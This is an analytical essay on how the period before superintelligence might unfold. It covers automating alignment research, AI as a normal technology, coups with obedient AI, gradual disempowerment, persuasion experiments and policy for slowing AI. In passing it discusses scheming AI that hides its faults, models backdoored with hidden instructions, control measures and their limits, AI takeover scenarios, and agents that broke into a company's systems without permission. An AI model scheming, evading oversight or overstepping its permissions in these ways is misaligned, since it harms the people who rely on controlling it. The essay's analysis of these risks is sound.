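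Carlsmith says he has no clever response to the more practical objections, which concern time, money and effort. Alignment is a young field with few experts and few examples of excellent work, so developers may lack the data to train an AI to do it well. A company might also obtain a capable and trustworthy research system but give it too little computing power, or too few months before the next generation arrives. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith argues that time still matters even when AI does nearly all the alignment work. A company ahead of its rivals can "burn" its lead by using that time for safety work without falling behind, but it gains only as many months as it was ahead.

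Critics also worry that companies could use this idea as an excuse for building dangerous systems, and that work on AI assistants for safety could speed up AI in general. Carlsmith concedes that companies may misuse the idea, but thinks people should judge separately whether it is true. He responds to the worry about speed by saying that safety researchers can concentrate on using AI well once it exists, and that they contribute very little to general progress compared with the industry. This last point is convincing for a small nonprofit but much less so for a leading AI company, which may cite its need for a better research assistant as a reason to build the next model.

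His reply to the problem of the first critical try is weaker still. He agrees that nobody can safely test whether a superintelligence would take over the world if it had a real opportunity. But he argues that people often predict behaviour in situations they have never tested. Before handing his acquaintance Bob a butcher's knife, for example, he can be confident that Bob will not stab him. That confidence comes partly from long experience of what people do with knives, and nobody has similar experience of AI that could take over. The reply is more persuasive for moderately capable systems, because people can choose to use AI that cannot take over and study it closely before they build anything stronger.

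### Handing safety research over to AI

Carlsmith's main goal is an AI that can safely do every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Following the researcher Jan Leike, he calls this an "alignment MVP", after the minimum viable product that a company builds before the finished one. A safe superintelligence would also be able to do alignment research, so an alignment MVP cannot be harder to build. If people could make superintelligence safe without help, they could also build the MVP and probably finish sooner. They might still be able to build the MVP even if they could not make superintelligence safe on their own.

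If weak systems are nearly as hard to align as powerful ones, as the pessimists suspect, aligning them first to help with safety work would make the problem little easier. Carlsmith doubts they are that hard, because he expects superintelligence to bring many problems of its own. He also considers whether any amount of expert-level research would be enough. If not, AI could still help by producing evidence that the problem is too hard, which might persuade people to stop building more powerful systems.

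Researchers can build such a system and still supervise its work. Carlsmith uses "hand-off" for the later point at which humans no longer play a meaningful part in ensuring that the research is safe and good. Before then, researchers could let an automated project run at full speed, read the results as they came in and intervene only when they saw a problem, while keeping the power to stop the work.

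The transfer would probably be gradual. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading version of the plan, in which AI agents do a growing share of alignment research as their abilities improve. Once developers have confirmed that the agents are not scheming, the agents start by writing code, running experiments and searching for weaknesses in other systems. The paper warns that even honest agents could produce convincing but badly wrong conclusions about safety.

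The reasons for trusting the AI have to change as people hand over more of the work. *Safety Cases* (2024) distinguishes four kinds of argument that a system is safe: that it is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm, and that credible AI advisers vouch for it. The first two are enough for a closely supervised research assistant. They stop being enough once people no longer check the work, because a system that decides how to train its successors could indirectly bring about almost any outcome. A hand-off therefore requires an argument that the system is trustworthy, and afterwards people would depend more and more on the judgment of AI advisers.

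The first system to receive this trust would need good judgement across the whole field, including the ability to choose the right problems and notice when an apparently successful method has failed. Current AI is so uneven that excellent programming would be poor evidence of such judgement. The system would also have to work equally hard whether or not anyone could check the result, and its developers would need evidence of this from situations in which it had a real chance to cheat. Finally, it would have to recognise the limits of its knowledge and report when the next system was not safe to build. Its developers would have to act on that report even if they had hoped for the opposite answer.

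The system would also have to produce successors with the same qualities, and small risks add up over many generations. If, for example, each of ten generations independently had a 95 per cent chance of being sound, the chance that all ten were sound would be about 60 per cent. Assuming independence may be too pessimistic, since a sound system should get better at checking the next one, or too optimistic, since a hidden flaw in the first system could affect every later check. Either way, the first hand-off should be tested much more strictly than an ordinary product release, and people should keep the ability to reverse it for as long as they can.

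### Why the order of abilities matters

Each of the three security factors would benefit from a different kind of AI. AI that forecasts well would improve risk evaluation, AI that helps rivals negotiate and verify agreements would make restraint easier, and AI that repairs software or detects attacks would extend the safety range. People will have better tools for managing the capability loop if these abilities arrive before AI automates AI research. Otherwise, people may have to develop and adopt the tools within months, while frontier AI is advancing fastest.

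*The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), by the research nonprofit Forethought, compares three possible sequences, including a "silent intelligence explosion" and a "turbocharged economy". In a silent intelligence explosion, AI changes the world only modestly until a breakthrough sets off rapid progress, so superintelligence appears in a society much like today's. Preparing to automate safety research and coordinate a slowdown would be especially valuable on that path. In a turbocharged economy, AI first spreads through business and science. Society gains wealth and practical experience with autonomous AI, but may also have mass unemployment, more concentrated power and governments that cannot keep up.

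In the third sequence, "epistemics first", AI changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate before it does most other work. Leaders might then understand their situation much better than they can now, and agreements that look hopeless today might become possible. The same systems could also mislead millions of people who had come to rely on them. Getting these tools early therefore helps only if they are trustworthy, and Forethought wants people to develop ways to measure this in advance.

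People can influence the order to some extent by funding some applications ahead of others and speeding up the adoption of existing tools. Forethought considers the silent path unusually dangerous and suggests moving away from it by advancing uses of AI that contribute little to superintelligence. The group admits that AI research might progress too quickly for other changes to come first, but thinks this less likely because technologies rarely make large jumps and existing AI already seems close to several important uses.

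That hope faces two difficulties. First, METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that the automation of AI research has already begun. Second, people do not automatically adopt useful tools. A government might have an excellent forecasting system and ignore it, and AI can help two states reach an agreement only if both want one. Carlsmith similarly argues that if political will is the main obstacle to a global pause on AI development, it is unclear how much AI labour would help.

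In most fields, people start out clearly ahead of machines. A field may then enter what some researchers call a cyborg period, when people and AI working together outperform either alone. The period ends when AI becomes good enough that human help adds nothing. Chess and Go have passed through all three stages. The cyborg period may offer the best chance to change the outcome, because people have more power than before and still make the decisions. Ideally, alignment research and diplomacy would enter their cyborg periods before AI research leaves its own. These periods could be short, and teams that had already practised working with AI would make better use of them.

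Forethought argues that people today may have more influence over the earliest of these changes than over later ones, because they can predict the early changes more accurately and people who come later won't be able to affect them. Later problems will probably attract more human attention, and by then large amounts of AI labour may be available to work on them.

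## The view that AI will remain a normal technology under human control

Yudkowsky and Carlsmith both expect the most important events to happen inside AI companies. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives more weight to what everyone else does with the companies' products. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they call normal technologies even though both transformed society. They see no sharp threshold beyond which AI becomes a superintelligent actor in its own right. They expect the intermediate stage to last for decades and people to influence it through legislatures, courts, regulators, employers and professions.

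In a September 2025 guide to their essay "AI as Normal Technology", published in their newsletter of the same name, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, and that many steps lie between building a more capable model and deploying it. Each step gives someone a chance to change the result. Their view therefore does not depend on AI progress slowing down, and an impressive new model does not refute it any more than a disappointing one supports it. They do not try to predict what comes after the next few decades. They point out that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have foreseen computers.

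### Why adoption may take decades

In a July 2026 lecture, published in AI as Normal Technology as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan divides AI's development and adoption into four stages. Researchers improve AI models, companies build products around them, early users learn what the products are good for, and finally organisations and laws adapt. He expects the last stage to take decades and thinks it has barely begun, even in software, where people adopted AI early.

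His main precedent is electricity. Factory owners first swapped their steam engines for electric generators and changed nothing else, with poor results. The large gains came once they realised that electricity could carry power to any part of a building, which let them arrange the machines around an assembly line. They took 40 years to work this out and to change how factories trained and hired workers.

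Software engineers may face a similar delay. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of their work. They also have to find out what customers need, fit the product into existing systems and take responsibility for it. If AI made coding ten times as fast and changed nothing else, a project would still take 70 per cent as long as before. Even instant coding would make engineers only one and a half times as productive.

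People adopt AI more slowly where mistakes can cause serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as by predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. One tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because engineers had to expand trials slowly to keep them safe.

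Unreliability is another obstacle. An agent that scores 70 per cent on a test might always succeed on the same 70 per cent of tasks, so a company could give it only those. Or it might fail unpredictably three times in ten on any task, which would make it nearly useless without supervision. The benchmarks that Narayanan's team examined do not distinguish between these cases, so the team measured whether agents perform consistently, cope with small changes, recognise their own failures and avoid irreversible mistakes. Across models released by three leading companies over about two years, accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

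### What self-improvement would change

Narayanan takes self-improving AI seriously, but he thinks people confuse it with humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. Achieving one of these does not automatically bring the others. A company might claim self-improvement because its AI tries many small changes to a model and keeps the ones that work, but researchers have long been able to automate that process. Replacing the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers worldwide would be a far greater achievement. He expects AI to improve most in qualities that are easy to measure, such as speed and efficiency, and to lag in creativity, for which nobody has a clear test.

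Even a very capable AI would face limits outside the computer. Clinical trials, for example, often require thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years. Some tasks also have a limit on how well they can be done. Weather forecasting has one because the atmosphere is chaotic. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people with good tools are already near the limit in many fields. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Winning more debates than people would not be enough to refute the second prediction.

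In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) uses a simple model to estimate how much intelligence helps when progress requires experiments. An agent chooses the best available hypothesis a fraction β of the time. Otherwise it chooses at random from a pool in which a fraction r of the hypotheses are productive. Its chance of choosing a productive hypothesis is therefore β + (1 − β)r. If r is 10 per cent, an agent with a β of 0.9 chooses a productive hypothesis 91 per cent of the time, and one with a β of 0.1 does so 19 per cent of the time. The first agent progresses almost five times as fast. Whatever the value of r, its advantage cannot exceed ninefold, the ratio of the two values of β.

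The time each test takes still limits both agents. In Luuk's simulations, an agent with perfect judgement finished in 9.4 units of time when tests were quick, as in software, and in 902 when each test took 100 times as long, as in a laboratory. In Luuk's model, intelligence improves the choice of experiments but never makes them shorter or more informative, which probably understates the value of intelligence. Luuk also accepts that the limits are much weaker in purely digital work, which includes most AI research.

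### Withholding power from AI

Narayanan and Kapoor think that power, the ability to change one's environment, matters more than intelligence. People today have much the same brains as their ancestors but can do far more because they have more knowledge and better tools. They see AI as another such tool, so better AI also makes the people who use it more capable. People with AI need to stay more powerful than AI acting alone, and they can help ensure this by refusing to give AI systems authority. In his lecture, Narayanan argues that a world in which AI owned companies and hired and fired people would already be a catastrophe for democracy and human dignity, even if the AI were aligned.

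They therefore rely more on control than on alignment. Organisations can audit a system before using it, monitor it while it runs and give it access only to what its task requires. Luuk's simulations offer some support for this approach. In digital work, a highly intelligent agent progressed 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one, but only 2.8 times as fast when some steps required slow outside authorisation.

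Deliberate misuse is a harder problem for this view, because an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adapt. Kapoor and Narayanan concede this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their economic argument in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) but thought the dangers of AI might justify restricting which models companies release. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that rivals can match the most capable models within months, so restrictions gain little time and require ever more intrusive enforcement.

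Kapoor and Narayanan favor investing in resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Against biological attacks, governments could improve the screening of synthetic biology orders and track dangerous materials. Programs that find software flaws on a scale no human could match have been freely available for years, and cybersecurity defenders use them routinely. But they admit that many schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and that the US government is not good at the coordinated work resilience requires. These are serious weaknesses in a plan that depends on ordinary institutions.

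### The evidence from businesses

American firms have taken up AI gradually. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which uses a nationally representative Census Bureau survey, reports that 18 per cent of firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighted by employment, the share was 32 per cent, because large firms use AI more. The firms expected adoption to reach 22 per cent within six months. The share stayed between 17 and 20 per cent from December to early May, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The survey then found 22 per cent in July 2026 on the same question. If the share kept rising by four points every eight months, half of firms would use AI by early 2031, though adoption of a new technology often speeds up before it levels off.

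Older figures from the survey are not comparable because the Census Bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services until November 2025, when it widened the question to all business functions (Federal Reserve 2026). Surveys of individuals give higher figures. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that about 41 per cent of people said they used generative AI for work in November 2025. But people can count as users without using AI much. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 study in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

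Signs of wider economic change are still faint. The August 2024 study implied a gain in labour productivity of less than one percentage point. In their reply to Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan cite his observations from May 2026 that economic growth had been average, that unemployment was below 5 per cent, and that employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. Narayanan adds in his lecture that employment of translators has stayed roughly stable, although AI translation came close to human quality almost a decade ago. This evidence fits the comparison with electricity, but it would also fit a technology whose effects are delayed by a few years.

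### Fast adopters and escaped agents

AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. The group's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, also from 2025, objects that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious adopters, such as hospitals, when the most aggressive ones set the pace. AI companies face little regulation, know their own tools better than anyone and use new models immediately. Slow adoption in hospitals therefore need not delay the automation of AI research, and a resulting superintelligence could help remove the obstacles to adoption elsewhere. METR's finding that AI has already sped up Anthropic's research considerably strengthens this objection.

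Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better technical design cannot remove the external obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI. They are also testing how well AI can do AI research. Their team gives agents a few thousand dollars and a problem that other researchers have already studied but not yet published on, so those researchers can judge the result. In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe two case studies from August 2026 as early evidence that agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. Two cases make a very small sample, and they are weak evidence about the next generation of models. In a footnote to their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves self-improvement.

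The critics also question whether the supposed speed limits are fixed. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so self-driving cars may have taken decades only because current AI needs so much experience to learn. An AI that learned more from less data could shorten many such delays. This argument is good for driving but weaker for clinical trials, where researchers have to wait to see how patients' bodies respond.

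On safety, AI Futures Project accepts that control can work for AI near the human level but expects it to fail against far more capable AI. It compares the problem to espionage, where an intelligence agency with excellent computer security still has to worry about whether its staff are loyal. AI agents have already acted on real systems without permission, most prominently in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist, told Scientific American that models had become powerful enough for failed tests to affect real systems, although the damage disclosed so far was limited. The incident supports Narayanan and Kapoor's advice not to rely on alignment alone, but it counts against the claim in their 2025 guide that controlling AI without alignment does not seem particularly hard.

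### What would count for or against the view

In November 2025 the two groups published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They define "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work on its own and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people do faster and more cheaply. Both groups expect AI to behave broadly like a normal technology until strong AGI is developed. They also agree that if companies develop and deploy it within a decade, the normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful. The three signatories from *AI 2027* gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for the development of strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would require a long process of learning from the real world, and expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

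Both sides expect gradual adoption before strong AGI, so another year of slow adoption growth in the Census survey would hardly help us choose between them. High benchmark scores would hardly help either, because both sides thought AI might outscore human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028.

Evidence from inside AI companies would be more informative. It would count against Narayanan and Kapoor's view if a company handed most of its research to AI and progress kept accelerating, especially on problems whose answers are hard to check. It would support their view if experiments, hardware or a lack of real-world data held such a company back. If agents soon became reliable enough to take over whole jobs without years of reorganisation, their comparison of AI with electricity would look much weaker. An AI that clearly beat the best human forecasting teams would refute one of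 their predictions.

Outsiders might be late to see the most important parts of this evidence, because companies can automate their research without telling anyone. Both groups say that rapid, secret improvement in AI would be dangerous and that governments should watch for it. They want companies to promptly disclose what their systems can do, how they control them and what has gone wrong.

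## The view that much will be settled before superintelligence arrives

Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to have decades to adapt to AI, while others expect an intelligence explosion within years. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that people will decide much of the long-run outcome before any superintelligence exists to help them. They reject the view, held by some who expect an explosion within years, that only alignment deserves work now. Those who hold it reason that if superintelligence is misaligned, it will take over and no other preparation will matter, and that an aligned one can solve the remaining problems better than people could.

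"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" forecasts that AI will produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, and illustrates this by imagining the century after 1925 happening ten times as fast. In that version, the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project starts, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev in the Cuban missile crisis. Human thought, elections and treaty negotiations would not speed up, so many important decisions would fall to whatever leaders and rules were already in place.

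### Problems that cannot wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that people should leave some problems for later. Searching for new drugs by hand today will make a difference only until AI can search far better. Nanotechnology will probably also come late enough for AI to help manage it. But other problems may arrive before the AI that could solve them. AI might distort public debate, for example, before any AI is good enough to help govern how AI is used. The case for waiting is even weaker for a seizure of power, because whoever seized power would also control any later superintelligence and could stop it from restoring the balance.

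People are also setting precedents now. For example, governments are working out norms for autonomous weapons, and these norms could affect how many armed drones they build once drones become cheap. Such rules can stay in place for a long time, as the last major agreement on outer space did, almost unchanged, for nearly 60 years.

Other preparations take a long time. Countries need years to negotiate a treaty or set up an institution, and better advice would not necessarily shorten that much. Politicians and chief executives usually hold their posts for years, and finding a successor can take months or longer. So the people in charge during an intelligence explosion will mostly be those whom voters and company boards chose beforehand. They will rely on what they already know, since they may have no time to learn the basics once it starts.

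Early work can also affect what help people get from superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse noted in 2025 that American and British civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use the best public models. If such restrictions remain, governments may lack good advice when they most need it. Developers are already choosing whether their systems flatter users or challenge them, and later systems may inherit those choices. AI researchers also have some influence, because companies depend on their labour and researchers could jointly refuse to work for a reckless one. They will lose most of that influence once AI can do their jobs.

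A sceptic can still reply that alignment should come first, because other preparations matter only if it succeeds. But even a 50% chance that alignment fails would only halve the expected value of those preparations, which still leaves a lot. The best use of one more person's time also depends on how many people already work on each problem. And the two kinds of work overlap, since a careful leader is more likely to delay a system that looks misaligned.

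### A bargain that expires

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will build superintelligence first. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it got there first. They argue that both would gain, because a guaranteed 20 per cent of all resources is worth more than a 20 per cent chance of getting everything.

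Whether that is true depends on how much a country values additional resources. If twice as much is always twice as good, the guarantee and the gamble are worth the same. But most people value each addition less as they get richer. Suppose value rises with the square root of resources, so four times as much is only twice as good. If everything is worth 1, a guaranteed fifth is worth about 0.45, while the gamble is worth 0.2. A country with these preferences would prefer any guaranteed share above 4 per cent to the gamble.

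The same calculation shows what a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning would accept:

| | Chance of winning everything | Smallest acceptable share if value is proportional to resources | Smallest acceptable share if value follows the square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| Rival | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Left to bargain over | | 0% | 32% |

In the square-root case, if the leader's chance of winning is p, the leader needs at least p² of the total to accept a deal, and the rival needs at least (1 − p)². That leaves 2p(1 − p) to bargain over, which is half the total when the two are level, 32 per cent when the leader's chance is 80 per cent, less than 10 per cent when it is 95 per cent, and nothing once the winner is certain. Countries that wait to see who is ahead before they negotiate may therefore find that the leader no longer has a reason to agree.

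If value is proportional to resources, the two rivals can still gain by avoiding a dangerous race. A race with a one-in-ten chance of ruining everything would cut their chances of winning to 72 and 18 per cent. By avoiding it, they could divide the remaining 10 per cent between them. But a government that mainly wants to dominate its rival may not care about these gains.

Enforcement is a bigger problem, because the winner could break its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that it would be very hard to make such promises credible, and hope that AI could help. For the bargain to work, the means of enforcing it would have to exist before either side won. Similar reasoning applies within a country. Almost everyone in the United States might agree today that no small group should be able to take over the government, but people who later discover that AI could give them that power will have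 a reason to oppose safeguards against it.

### Seizing power with obedient AI

A head of government who wanted to rule without consent could gradually replace soldiers, police and officials with AI that obeys only their office. Each replacement might look like routine cost-cutting, until too few people remained to stop the leader by refusing orders. An insider at an AI company could act more secretly by hiding instructions in a model that the armed forces later adopt. Hackers might also take control of automated forces that someone else had built.

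These plans would only require AI that can do the work of loyal soldiers, analysts and administrators, not superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the danger of such a coup to come before that of a takeover by AI itself, because AI can seize power more easily with the help of people who already have some. A misaligned AI acting alone would have to acquire money, computers and allies while hiding its plans from its operators. A president or company head already has many of these resources and may be able to order the operators to cooperate.

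Alignment alone would not prevent this, since a plotter wants AI that does exactly what its owner asks. Developers could train AI to refuse, but they would have to decide in advance when it should. For example, if an AI is instructed to obey both the US Constitution and the president, they would have to decide how confident it must be that an order conflicts with the Constitution before it refuses. An army could not use a system that refused too readily, but a system that decided constitutional questions for itself would have considerable power.

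A plotter who replaced people with AI would also remove those who might notice that the AI was misaligned. A human coup could therefore make an AI takeover possible, which ought to deter a sensible plotter. Replacing soldiers would also take time, because today's armies consist mostly of people and armed robots would have to be built in large numbers. AI could help with surveillance, hacking and administration much sooner, but a plotter might still need human soldiers to hold a capital city.

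MacAskill and Moorhouse want democratic countries to share the data centres and the main parts of the chip supply chain, and to keep the best AI available to many parties. They would still restrict especially dangerous knowledge, such as how to design biological weapons, because wide access also helps people who want to use AI for attacks.

### Whether one developer could pull far ahead

A slow takeoff in Christiano's sense seems to make world domination unlikely, since many competitors would advance together. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, disagreed in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). He accepted Christiano's comparison with an Industrial Revolution running ten to a hundred times faster, but put the chance that a single AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30 per cent or more.

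He argued that since the Industrial Revolution, a country with a 30-year lead in technology could have conquered the rest of the world. Germany in 1939, for example, would probably have defeated the whole world of 1910. If progress were ten times faster, the equivalent lead would be three years, and if it were a hundred times faster, about four months. A company could get that far ahead without inventing more than everyone else combined, because it could use its own secret ideas as well as everything others published, while its rivals had only the published ideas and their own secrets. He also did not expect spying to speed up as much as research. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its first bomb.

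He later explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage) that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with one measured in time. If two identical cars enter a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90 per cent of their acceleration instead comes from a wind that pushes both equally, as published research helps all developers, the distance between them grows only slightly and the first car's lead in time shrinks dramatically.

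The correction matters for the claim that a six-month lead becomes worth five years of progress when research runs ten times faster. The claim holds only if the leader stays six months ahead by the calendar. If its only advantage is the ideas that put it six months ahead today, rivals working ten times faster would catch up in less than three weeks. To stay ahead, the leader would have to make a large share of the progress itself and keep it secret.

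Kokotajlo still maintains in his review that a lead of a few months to three years would probably be decisive, and that such leads are fairly common. He thinks a company that did 30 per cent of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage. He imagines the company taking over its government through lobbying, activism and some trickery instead of fighting it. This seems more plausible than military conquest, though it depends on how easily a company can capture the institutions that regulate it.

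### What could make a regime last

Regimes end when their leaders die, successors change course, supporters defect, citizens rebel or rivals defeat them. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe ways AI could make most of these events less likely. Surveillance and reliable lie detection would help rulers find opponents early. AI officials could keep the same loyalties indefinitely. Religions and constitutions have lasted for centuries partly because people can copy their texts without changing them, and AI could let people copy a working regime in much the same way. Brain technology might let people make their own beliefs, or those of their children, permanent.

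A rival state could still defeat such a regime. Lock-in is therefore more likely if one country becomes stronger than all the others combined, or if the major powers agree on a world government to manage rapid change. The world government's constitution could last for an extremely long time because no other state would compete with it. Countries could also irreversibly bind their automated armies to a treaty, so that it would hold even if both sides later regretted it.

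A regime does not have to be permanent for this to matter. One with a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each year has an even chance of surviving for 69 years. If AI reduced the yearly risk to 0.01 per cent, that period would be about 6,900 years. Nobody knows whether AI could reduce the risk that far. Even if copies of an AI stay identical, the world they govern will change, and a regime that cannot change its values may adapt badly to events its founders never imagined.

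### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose control gradually, without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures may serve people more because they need human work than because people vote and choose what to buy. AI could remove that need even if every system did what its user asked.

For over a century, about 60 per cent of US output has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending is around 70 per cent of output. Businesses therefore need people as both workers and customers. A company might first give AI routine tasks, then let it choose suppliers and investments because companies that wait for human approval are too slow to compete. People who expect AI to take a job have less reason to train for it, which makes human workers even less competitive. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues,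 wages rise at first and then collapse before AI has taken over every task. Rising wages today would therefore be weak evidence of what happens later.

As wages fall, people can buy less and businesses have less reason to serve them. People might still live comfortably on investments or payments from the state, while having less and less say in what the economy produces. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy until they could no longer afford necessities.

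Governments have needed healthy taxpayers, educated workers and willing soldiers, which has given them a reason to provide schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state that lives on taxes from AI companies with present states that live on oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. If AI also ran the police and the army, citizens would have little chance of resisting by protest, and there would be no soldiers to refuse an order to fire on them.

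Culture has also depended on people. Harmful ideas have often spread, but those that badly damaged their communities tended to die out with them. AI that writes, recommends and discusses ideas could keep spreading them even if their human followers died out. A small example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, and the posts became training data for later models. Some models from other companies now behave similarly with little prompting.

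Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might notice the process and still fail to stop it, because companies that gain from automation can use the money to influence politics and public opinion. Even a successful response might create a new weakness. If the state taxed AI companies and shared out the money, people would depend on the government for income at a time when it needed them less.

This mechanism is plausible, but a state's dependence on its citizens may matter less than Kulveit and colleagues suppose. Retired people do little paid work, yet they have great political influence in many democracies. Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered oil, and it has remained one. Established rights can evidently outlast some loss of dependence. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, and Norway still needs its citizens' labour, so neither case shows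 what would happen if a state needed almost nobody's work. Norway's experience does suggest that countries should secure strong rights before the new income arrives.

Another reply is that aligned AI advisers would warn people and help them protect their interests. But a warning would not save a company owner whose competitors continued to automate. The advisers would have to help many people reach and enforce an agreement, which is much harder than giving individuals good advice. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes theories of gradual disempowerment on different grounds, for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. This is a good point, because mass unemployment or political unrest could well interrupt that progress. An interruption would give people time, though businesses would still have reasons to hand more work to the AI they already had.

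Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. They want people to start by measuring disempowerment, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much popular culture people still create. Such figures could reveal a loss of human influence that economic growth would hide.

### Experiments on persuasion

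Persuasion is one AI ability that could affect elections and policy long before superintelligence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on it, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A later experiment used the same method with professional canvassers.

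| Human persuaders | Change in agreement compared with the unrelated chat | AI's advantage over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions practising against the AI and studying what it would have written in their place, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

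The AI's main advantage seems to have been how much information it could supply. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short replies at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect well, whether or not the claims were true, and participants were poor at noticing false ones. So the companies that train these systems will have much of the responsibility for their accuracy, and could gain influence by choosing which causes their AI will argue for.

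In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the unrelated chat, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. This comes closer than a debate does to testing Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion, but giving part of a £1 bonus to a children's charity is a very small sacrifice.

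Most of the effect on opinions faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The researchers also found no lasting effect on willingness to donate. A brief conversation therefore seems more likely to influence a vote held that week than to change someone's politics permanently. The participants were volunteers who had agreed to talk to a stranger, and people who encounter political messages in ordinary life may pay less attention. But hundreds of millions of people now talk to chatbots every week, and repeated conversations could have larger effects than a single one.

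## The view that governments should make the intermediate stage longer

Those who want governments to lengthen the intermediate stage think people can choose how long it lasts. The speed of AI progress depends on how much computing power companies use for research, how much of that research they hand to AI, and how freely they can try new methods. Governments could regulate all three. Supporters of delay disagree about how long it should last, whether AI should keep improving in the meantime, and how to make rivals comply.

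Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures Project gave his main reason for delay in a July 2026 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He thought there was an even chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, and that a few months would then be far too little time to align a superintelligence. A misaligned system might hide its faults, developers would probably have to stop and start again several times, and the safe methods might be slower than the unsafe ones. He doubted that human researchers could finish the work alone even in a decade, but thought they might in that time produce trustworthy AI researchers, which could then finish it within a few years.

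### Rules that one country could adopt

Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, propose measures that a government could start without a treaty. The first is to find out how far companies have automated their own research, which current reporting laws largely don't cover. Companies could report how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide spending between staff, experiments and AI labour, and what has gone wrong. Independent evaluators could also test systems before companies use them internally, or work inside the companies, much as government inspectors work at American nuclear plants.

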